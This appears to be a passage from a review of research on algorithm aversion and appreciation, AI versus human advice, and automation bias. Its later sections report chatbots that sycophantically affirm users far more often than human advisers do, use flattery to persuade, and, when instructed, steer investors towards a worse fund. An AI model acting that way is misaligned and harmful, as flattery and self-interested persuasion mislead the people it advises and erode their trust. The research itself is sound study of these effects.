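The preference for the model weakened when the alternative was the participant's own judgment. Logg and colleagues gave 403 people the airline task from Dietvorst's Study 3a and asked them to choose which estimate would determine their bonus. None had seen the model perform. In the group choosing between the model and another participant, 88 per cent chose the model, compared with 66 per cent in the group choosing between the model and themselves. Confidence in the model was almost identical in the two groups (3.80 and 3.72), but people were more confident in their own estimate (2.86) than in a stranger's (2.53). The 22-point drop therefore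 seems to come from people's greater confidence in themselves rather than a lower opinion of the model.

The effect also shrank among professionals. Logg and colleagues compared 70 people who worked in US national security with 301 people recruited online. Both groups estimated the weight of the man in the photograph and the probability of three events, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The online group gave the algorithm more weight than the human advisers. The professionals gave little weight to either, so they were not averse to algorithms in particular.

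Ignoring the algorithm made the professionals less accurate. Over the three forecasts, the two groups did about equally well with human advice, but the online group did better with the algorithm's. It did so even though one piece of advice was poor, giving only a 12 per cent chance of sanctions over a cyber attack, sanctions that were imposed on 29 December 2016. The comparison can't show that expertise was the cause, because all but three of the professionals were men, they were older on average, and the two groups may have differed in many other ways.

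### How one person can show both reactions

Someone who took part in all of these experiments could show both algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion without contradicting herself. She would move 45 per cent of the way towards a number if she thought an algorithm produced it, and 30 per cent if she thought people did. She would bet on the algorithm over a stranger without hesitation, but would be less sure about betting on it over herself. After watching it miss ten times in a row, she would bet on herself.

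The two literatures seem to conflict mainly because people have read each as a general claim about liking or disliking algorithms. Logg and colleagues point out that later papers cite Dietvorst's work as evidence that people trust humans more than computers, although Dietvorst studied the effect of seeing an algorithm err.

Logg's results have a similar limit. The human advisers were ordinary participants, not experts, except for the forecasters whose advice appeared in the study of professionals.

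### Three attempts to pool the evidence

In 2025, three teams published meta-analyses of experiments that compared reactions to AI with reactions to humans. All use Cohen's d, which is the average response to AI minus the average response to a human, divided by the standard deviation of responses. A negative d means that people responded less favourably to AI.

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, proposed that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human and that the task doesn't need to be personalised to an individual. They pooled 163 studies, which covered 93 kinds of decision, from detecting fraud to job interviews, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025). Coders rated each kind of decision on capability and personalisation. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, looked at how consumers' reactions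 varied with the kind of AI, the research method and the year. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, estimated how features such as capability and a humanlike manner affect people's acceptance of AI. They included only peer-reviewed work from the upper half of each field's outlets.

| Meta-analysis | Studies | Effect sizes | Participants | Average d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | 163 | 442 | 82,078 | 0.27 if AI seems more capable and personalisation unnecessary; −0.50 otherwise |
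| Zehnle and colleagues | 172 | 440 | 76,142 | −0.21 |
| Li and colleagues | 136 | 287 | 119,358 | −0.15 |

A d of −0.21 is a small difference. If responses to both sources are normally distributed with the same spread, a randomly chosen person responding to AI would be more favourable than one responding to a human 44 per cent of the time. With no difference, the figure would be 50 per cent. The same calculation gives 46 per cent for Li's average, and 58 and 36 per cent for Qin's two estimates.

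The average effect is a poor guide to what a particular hospital or bank should expect, because effects vary so much between studies. Zehnle and colleagues' statistical output, *Descriptive Statistics*, gives a range of −1.20 to 0.78 for the true effect in a new study of this kind. If true effects are normally distributed, about a third of them favour AI. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people are similarly divided. In simple choices between a human and an algorithm across diverse settings, about half preferred each. After learning something about the algorithm, many moved towards it, but many others did not.

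The agreement between Zehnle's average and Li's is weaker evidence than it looks, because their samples probably overlap a good deal. Both teams searched for much the same kind of experiment over the same period.

### What the averages mix

Many of the experiments in these meta-analyses study AI that carries out a task rather than advising on it. Li and colleagues coded 153 of their 287 effect sizes as involving AI that acts with little or no human intervention. After adjusting for other differences between studies, they found that acceptance of such AI was 0.34 lower than acceptance of AI that only advises. Zehnle and colleagues estimate −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy and −0.05 for AI with limited autonomy, though the second figure could easily be due to chance. Much of the average reluctance therefore seems to be about handing over a decision, which people don't have to do when they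 can still reject an algorithm's recommendation.

A fourth meta-analysis, summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, provides some evidence against this reading. It found that people generally preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but showed no significant preference when they only evaluated what a human or an AI had produced. The preference for human advice was weaker when the decision felt remote, for example because it had little personal relevance. Antoniou's null result fits this pattern, since participants marked answers to objective and subjective questions without having to act on them. Guessing a stranger's weight has little personal relevance, which may have made participants in Logg's experiments more willing to take the algorithm's advice.

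The averages also combine what people think, feel and do. Zehnle and colleagues estimate −0.11 for judgments such as how competent the AI is, −0.31 for feelings about it and −0.22 for behavioural responses. So people may rate an algorithm almost as highly as a human and still feel worse about using it. Li and colleagues found similar averages for attitudes (−0.12) and behaviour (−0.17), but after adjusting for other differences between studies, they found that acceptance was 0.27 lower when researchers measured behaviour rather than attitudes. Their behaviour category includes stated intentions as well as actions.

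Findings on physical robots also differ. Zehnle and colleagues found far more negative reactions to robots (−0.83) than to algorithms (−0.24), though the robot figure rests on only 13 effect sizes. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI aversion in tourism*, likewise found stronger aversion to AI with a body. Their meta-analysis also found that aversion could reverse in embarrassing situations, where customers may be glad that a machine does not judge them. But Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation for robots than for algorithms. These results may be compatible, because Qin's result concerns appreciation, which they argue occurs only where AI seems capable and personalisation unnecessary. People may welcome a robot for moving boxes but not for nursing, so the average would depend on which jobs researchers studied.

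The average effect also varies with the research method. Zehnle and colleagues estimate it at −0.38 when participants compared AI and a human side by side and −0.19 when each participant saw only one of them, perhaps because the comparison draws attention to the source. They also conclude that effects shrink as experiments become more realistic, though the individual comparisons in their output support this only weakly. The average was closer to zero when participants had money at stake (−0.16 compared with −0.22) and when researchers recorded behaviour (−0.14 compared with −0.23), but both differences could be due to chance. In field settings the average was −0.25, slightly more negative than elsewhere.

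### Change over time

Zehnle and colleagues estimate that reluctance has fallen, with an average of −0.42 for research published from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 from 2020 on. Judgments of competence rose from −0.31 to 0.02, so in the later period people no longer rated AI as less able than humans. Feelings toward AI improved even more, from −0.60 to −0.17, but were still negative.

This does not prove that the public changed its mind, because researchers may have changed the tasks they study. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by adjusting for features of the AI, the task, the participants and the method, and still found that acceptance rose by 0.02 a year. If acceptance kept rising at that rate, the average reluctance they found (−0.15) would disappear in seven or eight years.

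Reactions to today's chatbots could be quite different from any of these figures. The newest articles in Zehnle's data date from 2023, and the list in the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* ends in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. In 397 of Zehnle's 440 effect sizes, participants only read a text. Many were therefore reacting to a sentence or two about an algorithm, while people who use a chatbot every day can draw on their own experience. The trend is a reason to expect less reluctance now, but it doesn't show whether people rely on chatbots too much.

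### Testing the explanations

Some of the variation could come from the tasks. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. They ran four online laboratory studies with over 1,400 participants and two online field studies with over 56,000. In *Let the Machine Decide*, they explain that consumers credit machines with logic but not with emotion or intuition, and so expect them to do badly at tasks where a human would rely on these.

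People's views of what is subjective can also change. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* compared two Facebook advertisements for dating advice from an algorithm. One only offered the advice, and the other, which more people clicked on, added that quantifiable data are the best way to choose whom to date. The framing made the algorithm more attractive, but both advertisements offered an algorithm, so the study can't show whether people would have preferred a human matchmaker.

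Other evidence suggests that subjectivity matters less than this. Logg's participants gave an algorithm more weight even when they predicted romantic attraction. According to Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation*, Castelo and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Logg's participants judged on behalf of others, while people in studies of aversion decided for themselves. That explanation fits the matchmaking task well but the weight task poorly, since guessing a man's weight is not a decision on his behalf. Across their whole sample, Zehnle and colleagues found averages of −0.19 for objective tasks and −0.26 for subjective ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.37).

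In Dietvorst's experiments, it clearly matters whether people see the algorithm make errors, but this can't explain reluctance among people who have only read a description of an AI. Zehnle and colleagues found that people's responses depended on how well the AI performed relative to the human. The average was −0.53 when the AI performed worse, −0.23 when they performed equally well and −0.11 when the AI performed better. People still tended to prefer the human when performance was equal, and they did not clearly prefer the AI when it was better.

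The expertise of the human adviser explains more of the conflict. Zehnle and colleagues found an average effect size of −0.27 when the alternative was a human expert and 0.01 when it was someone without expertise, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.012). About four fifths of their effect sizes involved an expert, whereas Logg's participants mostly compared the algorithm with people like themselves. Logg and colleagues argue that a comparison with an expert is hard to interpret because nobody knows how much weight a single expert's advice deserves. Someone who prefers a doctor's recommendation to a program's may be prejudiced against programs, or may reasonably believe that the doctor knows more.

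Expertise can't explain everything, since Logg's participants favoured the algorithm rather than being indifferent. The figures also come from different studies, and those with a human expert may be more likely to involve medicine or law, where people could be reluctant to follow an algorithm's advice for other reasons.

Qin and colleagues' account adds personalisation. Their supplement divides the evidence into four groups. With eight outliers removed, the averages are:

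| | Personalisation seems unnecessary | Personalisation seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable than humans | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI does not seem more capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

Only the top left group shows appreciation, as the account predicts. Personalisation makes little difference unless AI seems more capable, presumably because people otherwise already have a reason to prefer the human. When AI does seem more capable, the difference is large. The claim that people reject even a more capable AI when they want individual treatment depends on the top right group, which has only 27 effect sizes from 14 samples. But when Qin and colleagues divided the contexts at the median ratings instead, that group grew to 56 effect sizes and its average was still −0.36.

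Qin and colleagues also tested whether emotional content could replace personalisation as an explanation, and found that it could not. Where AI seemed capable, the average was 0.07 for less emotional decisions and 0.18 for more emotional ones. Where it did not, the averages were −0.53 and −0.50. People may therefore avoid algorithms for subjective tasks, as Castelo found, largely because they doubt that algorithms can do them. Li and colleagues also found that perceived capability raised acceptance more than any other AI feature they examined.

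The main weakness of Qin's test is that coders, rather than the original participants, supplied the ratings. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, the coders judged how capable AI seemed in each context and how much personalisation the task required. The participants might have given different ratings, especially since the oldest articles date from 2000. People would disagree even today about some tasks, such as MIT Sloan's example of sorting CVs, which a recruiter may regard as impersonal work while the applicants want someone to consider them as individuals. The coders may also have rated AI as capable at a task partly because they already liked the idea of using it there, which would make the prediction partly circular.

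Qin and colleagues also found that appreciation was stronger for attitudes than for behaviour, in studies where each participant saw only one source, and in countries with low unemployment. Aversion was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use, which counts against the idea that familiarity with technology is enough to remove it. Even in the group where the account predicts appreciation, the 80 per cent prediction interval for a new study runs from −0.14 to 0.67, so some studies there should still find aversion.

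### A worked case: diagnosing skin cancer

Suppose a dermatologist thinks a woman's mole is harmless, but a program that has analysed a photograph of it gives a high probability of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. She has read that the program is right more often than dermatologists, and she must decide whose advice to follow.

If her reaction depends on how objective the question is, she should follow the program, because a laboratory can examine the tissue and settle whether the mole is cancerous. It should make no difference whether the mole is hers or a stranger's.

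The capability–personalisation account predicts that she will hesitate even if she believes the program is more accurate, because she wants someone to consider her own case. MIT Sloan uses skin cancer as an example of this. The hesitation should largely disappear if she is sorting anonymous photographs for a research project, and it should shrink if the program also asks about her family history and past sunburns. An experiment that varied only whose mole was in the photograph could test this account against the one based on objectivity.

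A patient may hesitate to trust a program that checks moles because the alternative is a trained dermatologist. If so, she should prefer the program when the alternative is a friend who has read about moles. If she hesitates because she wants to be treated as an individual, replacing the dermatologist with a friend should change her preference less, since a friend can also treat her that way, perhaps better than a busy doctor can. If she is put off only by the program's known errors, she has no reason to avoid it until she learns that it has missed a melanoma. Reluctance among patients who have never heard of it making a mistake would need another cause.

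Existing evidence on medical decisions does not settle the question, because the usual alternative to the algorithm is a doctor, who offers both expertise and personal attention. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite research by Shaffer and colleagues (2013) in which people preferred doctors who did not consult an algorithm to doctors who did. Neither expertise nor personal attention easily explains this preference, since both doctors are trained and can attend to the patient. Perhaps patients take the use of a program as a sign that the doctor is less skilled. Medicine also does not stand out in Zehnle and colleagues' pooled data, where the average for healthcare (−0.19) is close to the overall average and less negative than the figure for law and public safety (−0.45).

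The dermatologist faces a different choice, between the program and his own judgment. Logg's results for professionals suggest that he will barely change his mind, and that he would also give little weight to a colleague who disagreed with him. A hospital could test whether dermatologists object to the program in particular by showing them the same second opinion, labeled as coming from either a program or a colleague. If they gave it equally little weight under both labels, the main problem would be that they discount second opinions from any source, and building trust in the software would not address that.

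## Preferring an adviser and being influenced by one

A patient who would rather ask a dermatologist than a program about her mole may still change her mind just as much after reading the program's answer. An adviser's influence, or how far its advice moves her decision, can differ from both her preference (whom she would choose to advise her) and her rating of that adviser.

Much of the evidence on algorithm aversion concerns which of two advisers people prefer, often before they have seen advice from either. In a typical experiment on influence, people receive a single recommendation and decide how much to follow it. They can't choose the other adviser instead, so their preference may not matter much.

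### Preferring a person but using advice from either

*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023) measured preference and influence separately in two experiments, with 138 and 578 people. Participants rated their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI adviser) to 100 (strongly prefer a human one). They then played an investment game with money at stake, over 32 rounds in the first experiment and 26 in the second. In each round they chose an investment, saw advice from an AI or a human, and chose again. The average preference in the first experiment was 56.78, slightly favoring a human adviser. The mean weight of advice was 0.43, with no detectable difference between the two sources. The second experiment showed the same pattern.

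Kappes, Musso and colleagues (2026) have since published a series of such experiments, with over 1,250 people, in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. According to Ракурс's *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей*, most participants disliked AI and preferred human advisers, yet advice from a randomly assigned AI influenced them as much as advice from a person. The researchers compare this to learning styles, where someone may prefer watching a video but learn more from a text. They also note that young people dislike AI more than older people do, yet use it more.

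This paradox is smaller than it sounds, because a score of 56.78 is less than 7 points from indifference, and a preference that mild might make little difference to behaviour even if people always acted on it. In both of Musso's experiments, participants with strong preferences did give more weight to their preferred kind of adviser. The published abstract, *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, suggests that preference and the use of advice are independent, which seems too strong given that result. People's stated intention to take advice from a particular source predicted their behaviour better than their preference did, perhaps because an intention, unlike a preference, doesn't compare one source with another.

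Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes research in which participants tried to tell real faces from synthetic ones, with guidance from either AI or humans. Participants with more positive attitudes to AI did worse when their guidance came from AI, but not when it came from humans. The researchers did not assign these attitudes, so something else about the people who held them could explain the difference.

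In a third set of investment experiments, reported in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, Merkle (2025) gave 1,176 people recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. Participants followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them, but when they could choose their adviser, most chose the professional. Merkle's explanation is that people are unsure what AI can do until they see its recommendations. ChatGPT's advantage weakened when participants saw partway through how their investments were doing, which Merkle attributes to the results distracting them from the quality of the advice.

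The recommendations came from different sources, so ChatGPT's may have been better, or have looked better. That would explain why people followed them even if they had no liking for AI. It would also mean that people who pick the professional miss advice they would have found more satisfying. Outside the laboratory people usually choose their own adviser, so their preference can determine what advice they get even if it doesn't affect how much weight they give it.

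In other financial studies, people's preference for human advisers did affect their use of advice. In the University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024), 3,600 Americans saw predictions for the S&P 500 share index from human analysts, an AI or both, and favoured the human analysts. A share forecast is hard to judge on sight, so people may have relied on their opinion of the source. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment on investment decisions, found that adding a human to an AI-based service benefited consumers largely by making the advice more emotionally appealing.

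People can also like one machine better but follow another's advice more. Rambler's *Неожиданный эффект* describes four experiments by Sidney Scott-Sharoni, a doctoral student at Georgia Tech. In the first, participants answered questions, saw an AI agent's answers and could then change their own. The more humanlike the agent seemed to them, the less often they changed their answers. The second experiment used spoken advice on moral problems, such as what to do when a restaurant bill is too low. Participants liked a humanlike voice better but were more inclined to follow a robotic one. Scott-Sharoni suspected that people think of machines as more objective, which would make a robotic voice more persuasive.

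### Rating a chatbot highly without giving more or less

Musso's participants slightly preferred people and used both kinds of advice equally. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite preference but, again, no detectable difference in influence. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided beforehand how to split the prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. One group discussed the decision by text with ChatGPT-5.5, another with a fellow participant, and a third decided without advice. The final sample was 572 people, including the advisers. Neither the chatbot nor the human advisers were told to argue for a particular amount.

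Participants rated the chatbot 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human advisers. If the ratings were normally distributed, someone advised by the chatbot would give a higher trustworthiness rating than someone advised by a human about 74 per cent of the time. The gaps were similar for how rational the adviser seemed (0.98), how convincing the advice was (0.91) and how good it was (0.89).

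Donations averaged £25.80 after a conversation with the chatbot, £28.30 after one with a person and £30.40 without advice. None of these differences was statistically significant. There was also no difference between the two advisers after adjusting for what people had planned to give before the conversation. These initial plans strongly predicted their final decisions.

In Maier and colleagues' Bayesian analysis, the data were about five times as likely if the chatbot and the human had the same effect as if their effects differed. The evidence that chatbot advice had the same effect as no advice was weaker, with a ratio of only 2.4. The reported averages and test statistic give a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly £10 less to £1 more with the chatbot than with no advice, so the chatbot may have made people noticeably less generous. The group without advice also did not state an initial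 plan, and stating one could have had an effect of its own.

Conversations with the chatbot differed from those with human advisers in almost every respect. The chatbot wrote 525 words on average, compared with 65 for the humans, although the human conversations took a minute longer. It offered more facts about the charity and gave reasons for its recommendation more often. It suggested a specific amount in 64 per cent of conversations, compared with 33 per cent for humans. But the suggested amounts were nearly identical, averaging £36.70 from the chatbot and £35.90 from humans.

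That similarity is odd because when Maier and colleagues put the decision to the model directly, it gave the entire £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, both as a participant and as an adviser. In conversation, it accommodated what people already wanted, and its suggestions ended up close to those of advisers drawn from the same population as the people they advised. Testing the model on its own would therefore have been a very misleading way to predict its advice.

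### Advisers that agree

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree too readily with its user. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot affirmed what the participant was doing in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. Open challenges were rare from both (0 and 3 per cent respectively). Participants noticed that the chatbot was more agreeable, but the more an adviser of either kind seemed to go along with them, the less manipulative they thought the adviser was (a correlation of about −0.4 for both).

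An earlier study by Myra Cheng and colleagues, described in HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026), compared 11 AI models with people on thousands of requests for personal advice. The models agreed with the user 49 per cent more often than people did, so if people agreed with 40 users in 100, the models would agree with about 60. Maier and colleagues object that most of the human answers came from Reddit, a discussion site where people tend to be argumentative. In their own study, the human advisers talked live with the people they advised, and the chatbot still agreed more, at least about this one decision.

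Agreement could help explain why people rate an adviser highly without changing their decisions. If a person plans to give £30 and the adviser says that £30 is a fine amount, she has good reason to like the advice but no reason to change the amount.

An adviser that agrees with people can still influence them by making them surer of themselves. Cheng and colleagues had more than 2,400 people talk with either sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbots. People trusted the sycophantic ones more and were more inclined to rely on them again. Talking with them also made people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise to the other person in a conflict.

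An adviser that disagrees with its users may lose their goodwill without changing their minds. In a University of Michigan study, reported in Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?*, 482 American adults made a choice about a personal dilemma, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated, and then read an AI's response. Agreement raised their confidence, but disagreement did not significantly lower it. Participants the AI disagreed with saw it as more like a machine and were less interested in using one for such conversations again. The dilemmas were hypothetical and had no correct answer, and participants read a single response instead of debating with the AI.

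### When chatbots moved people more

In other experiments the chatbot argued for a position, and it changed more minds than people did. Jones and colleagues gave participants 30 difficult questions on subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. Students in a preliminary test got 47 per cent right, about what guessing would produce. The fourth experiment compared a language model with human advisers. Participants discussed five of the questions for up to five minutes each. The adviser argued for an assigned answer, and participants learned the correct one after each conversation.

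Participants accepted the model's advice more often than a person's (83 compared with 65 per cent), and a perfect record, rather than being right half the time, increased the model's influence more than a person's. Across the experiments, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. Flattery differs from agreement, since an adviser can compliment someone's reasoning while trying to change her answer.

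Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, compared advisers on a financial choice where one option was better in every possible outcome. Participants decided how much of a regular income to put into an index fund, then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Each provider charged a fixed fee β on every purchase and took a share α of the final value. For someone who invests x in each period, the final value is

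(x − β) × (1 − α) × growth

where growth depends only on the index and is the same for both funds. Suppose provider A charges 1 per purchase and 5 per cent at the end, while B charges 3 and 2 per cent. For an investor who puts in 100 each time, A's fees leave 99 × 0.95 = 94.05 and B's leave 97 × 0.98 = 95.06, so B is better whether the market rises or falls. For one who puts in 50, A is better (46.55 compared with 46.06). These figures are only an illustration, but they show why participants could easily get the choice wrong, and why a wrong choice was a mistake whatever their attitude to risk.

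A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini had instructions to promote one of the two providers, picked at random. Compared with participants who had no advice, the share who chose correctly was 23.6 percentage points higher when the chatbot promoted the better provider and 29.3 points lower when it promoted the worse one. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) reports that fall as from 64 to 34 per cent. The whole study had 3,700 participants, according to the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026).

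Greubel and colleagues also told some participants that the chatbot belonged to their bank and that the bank had a financial interest in their choice. Another participant played the bank and earned a bonus if the investor chose the promoted provider. These investors had good reason to be suspicious of the advice, but there was no detectable difference in how much it influenced them.

The human advisers were participants who earned a commission if the investor chose the provider they had to promote. They also changed people's choices, but less than the bank's chatbot did. The share of correct choices was 9.9 percentage points higher with the chatbot than with the human advisers when they promoted the better provider, and 13.6 points lower when they promoted the worse one. The difference was smaller, but still present, when the human advisers were participants who said they worked as financial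 advisers.

AI seems to be more persuasive than even expert human persuaders. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money.

### Reconciling the results

The table sets out the five comparisons of AI and human advice in which researchers most clearly measured influence.

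| Study | Decision | What the AI had to do | Its influence compared with a human's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musso | Investment game | Recommend an investment | No detectable difference |
| Merkle | Investment | Recommend an investment | Greater |
| Maier and colleagues | Dividing a prize with a charity | Discuss the decision | No detectable difference |
| Jones and colleagues (fourth experiment) | Reasoning questions | Argue for an assigned answer | Greater |
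| Greubel and colleagues | Choosing between two funds | Promote an assigned provider | Greater |

One possible explanation is that chatbots have more influence where there is a right answer. A person who can't work out which fund is cheaper may defer to whoever explains it best, but she has less reason to defer to anyone about how generous she wants to be. However, the meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues found that people gave advice more weight on opinions and uncertain forecasts than on questions with a definite answer. The result with professional canvassers also counts against this explanation, because how much to give to charity is a matter of preference in both that experiment and Maier's.

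The adviser's instructions explain more. Rearranging the definition of the weight of advice gives

change in the decision = weight of advice × (advice − first answer)

An adviser's influence on the final decision therefore depends on how much weight people give its advice and how far that advice is from what they already intended. Suppose people give a chatbot's advice a weight of 0.6 and a person's 0.4. If both advisers suggest giving £5 more than planned, donations rise by £3 and £2, a difference that Maier and colleagues could easily have missed. If both argue that someone who planned to give £27 should give the whole £97, donations rise by £42 and £28, a difference that would be hard to miss. Greater trust changes decisions little when an adviser accommodates the user by staying close to what they planned, which an adviser with a position to defend can't do.

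If Maier's chatbot had stuck to the answer it gave when asked directly, it would have argued for £97. Repeating the experiment with instructions to defend that answer would show whether the chatbot's high ratings translate into influence when it argues for something people weren't already willing to give. Instructions can't be the full explanation, since ChatGPT had more influence in Merkle's study by making recommendations. They also don't explain by themselves why chatbots outperformed people who had the same assignment and, in Greubel's study, a commission.

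Doubts about the human advisers could also have made any effect of the adviser's identity look smaller. Maier and colleagues promised participants that there was no deception, but only 64 per cent of those talking to a person believed it was a person, whereas everyone talking to the chatbot knew what it was. If the adviser's identity matters only to people who believe it, a true effect of £4 would appear as about £2.60. Maier and colleagues repeated their main analyses with only those who believed they had a human adviser, and the donation result did not change. Disbelief is therefore an unlikely explanation, though this smaller group must have contained fewer than 100 people, and they may have been more trusting than the rest.

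AI and human advice can have similar effects when their content is similar. The University of Cologne's *When AI Becomes an Accomplice* describes an experiment that compared AI-generated advice with equivalent human advice. Advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest whether it came from AI or a person, but advice that encouraged honesty did not make them more honest. However, influence sometimes follows preference. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment by Babin and Chauhan (2026) in which people preferred human advice in economic games and behaved more generously after receiving it.

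In conversation, chatbots and human advisers rarely give the same content. Longer answers do not necessarily give a chatbot an advantage, since Maier's chatbot wrote eight times as much as the human advisers and did not shift donations any further. In Greubel's transcripts, the chatbot and the human advisers exchanged a similar number of messages, cited similar facts about fees and made clear recommendations about equally often. The chatbot's answers were longer and its language more analytical, but such features accounted for little of its advantage.

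Greubel and colleagues then had GPT-5 mini score how persuasive each conversation was. The chatbot's conversations scored much higher, and the scores accounted for a considerable share, but not all, of its advantage. This suggests that the chatbot made much the same arguments more persuasively. But GPT-5 mini also wrote the chatbot's advice, so its scores may be biased towards its own way of writing. The transcripts also include the investors' replies, so a conversation may have scored higher just because the investor sounded convinced.

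## Automation bias: following a system against the evidence

Investors had to work through the fees to discover that Greubel's chatbot was recommending the worse fund. In other settings, the evidence against a machine's advice is easy to see. Mosier and colleagues (1992) gave pilots a simulated engine fire in which an automated checklist advised them to shut down the wrong engine. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75 per cent of the pilots followed this advice, although other cockpit indicators contradicted it. Among pilots who used a traditional checklist, 25 per cent made the same mistake.

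Automation bias means following an automated system's output, or taking the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong, instead of checking other available evidence. For example, a pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction is displaying automation bias if the instruments show a discrepancy, but not if there was nothing to contradict the instruction.

### Errors of commission and omission

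Mosier and colleagues (1998) distinguish two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong prompt, as the pilots did when they shut down a healthy engine. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. For example, a pilot flying on autopilot may not notice that the plane has drifted from its planned altitude because no alarm sounds, even though the altimeter shows the drift.

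The judge–advisor system can reveal commission errors but not omission errors, because the judge always receives advice. To measure omission errors, a study needs a task in which something goes wrong and the automated system gives no alert.

A single output can lead to both kinds of mistake. Fingerprint examiners often work from a computer's ranked list of possible matches. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports that examiners make more false matches with prints at the top of the list and miss more true matches further down. They seem to treat a low rank as a reason to look less carefully, even though the list comes with no instruction to ignore the lower entries.

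It isn't always obvious whether contrary evidence was available. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as available only if someone with the expertise the job requires could have recognised the contradiction with reasonable effort, and they exclude cases where an impossible workload prevented checking. One of their examples is Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza to list potential targets. They cite evidence that analysts often approved its suggestions within seconds, and argue that if the analysts had no time to verify them, the resulting deaths were due to misuse of the system, not automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* describes the early reports of such hurried decisions as probably incorrect. The disagreement matters because training the analysts would do little good if their superiors gave them no time to check.

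### Complacency, and two degrees of bias

Complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system, whereas automation bias concerns how people reach a decision. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) measure complacency against manual control. People who supervise a system detect fewer malfunctions than people who do the task themselves. A supervisor who stops looking at the gauges is complacent even if nothing goes wrong, but makes an omission error only if there was a problem to notice.

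Automation bias and complacency overlap a good deal, and Parasuraman and Manzey trace both to excessive trust in automation. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, which looks like complacency, from strong automation bias, which doesn't. In the weak form, a person follows the system without consulting evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, the person has seen that evidence and follows the system anyway.

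Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug that the software recommends, even though the patient's record lists an allergy to it. The bias is weak if she never opened the record, and strong if she read about the allergy but assumed that the software must have taken it into account. A warning to check the record could help in the first case but not in the second, because she already knows about the allergy.

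The prescription looks the same in both cases, so researchers also need to know what the doctor looked at. Even that may not be enough, because a doctor can have the allergy on her screen and not register it. Parasuraman and Manzey point out that there is little evidence on whether people who look at contrary information give it too little weight or fail to take it in.

Two incidents from the 2003 Iraq war look closer to the strong kind. Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Jovchevski and colleagues cite later investigations which found that operators had accepted the system's threat classification even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. But accidents are poor evidence of a general tendency, since nobody knows what the same operators would have done without the system.

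### The simulated flight task

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) made that missing comparison in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Participants flew a simulated flight in which they had to monitor instruments and respond to events. One group had an automated aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable, and another did the same task without one. The aid's mistakes could have been caught by checking the instruments, which were always accurate.

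The group without the aid did better at the monitoring task. People with the aid missed events that it failed to flag (omission errors) and followed its instructions when these contradicted both their training and the instruments (commission errors).

This result is stronger evidence than a list of mistakes would be, because people also miss events when they work alone. The comparison shows that the aid made people worse at noticing events it did not flag. Whether the aid would do harm overall in practice depends on how often it fails. An aid that catches many events people would have missed could be worth having even if people miss more of the few it overlooks.

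### How the errors arise

The most common explanation of automation bias starts with divided attention. Once a system monitors the gauges, a pilot can spend more time on other tasks, which is usually the reason for installing it. But divided attention can't be the whole explanation, because Lyell and Coiera, who reviewed the research, found automation bias even when people had only one task, such as looking for cancer in a scan or interpreting a heart trace.

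People then use the prompt as a shortcut, because it gives them an answer without the effort of checking every instrument. The better the system, the less worthwhile checking seems. If a check takes half a minute and the system is wrong once in 20 cases, a person who checks everything finds an error every ten minutes on average. If it is wrong once in 200 cases, that person finds one every hour and forty minutes. Consistent with this, Lyell and Coiera's review found that people made more automation bias errors when a system was constantly very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving a system can therefore make people less likely to catch its remaining errors.

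People may also put less effort into checking a system's output because they feel that they share responsibility with it. The evidence for this is indirect. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research in which automation bias fell when people had to answer to others for their decisions, which is known as social accountability. That fits the idea of shared responsibility, but people who expect to justify a decision might take more care regardless of who they think is responsible.

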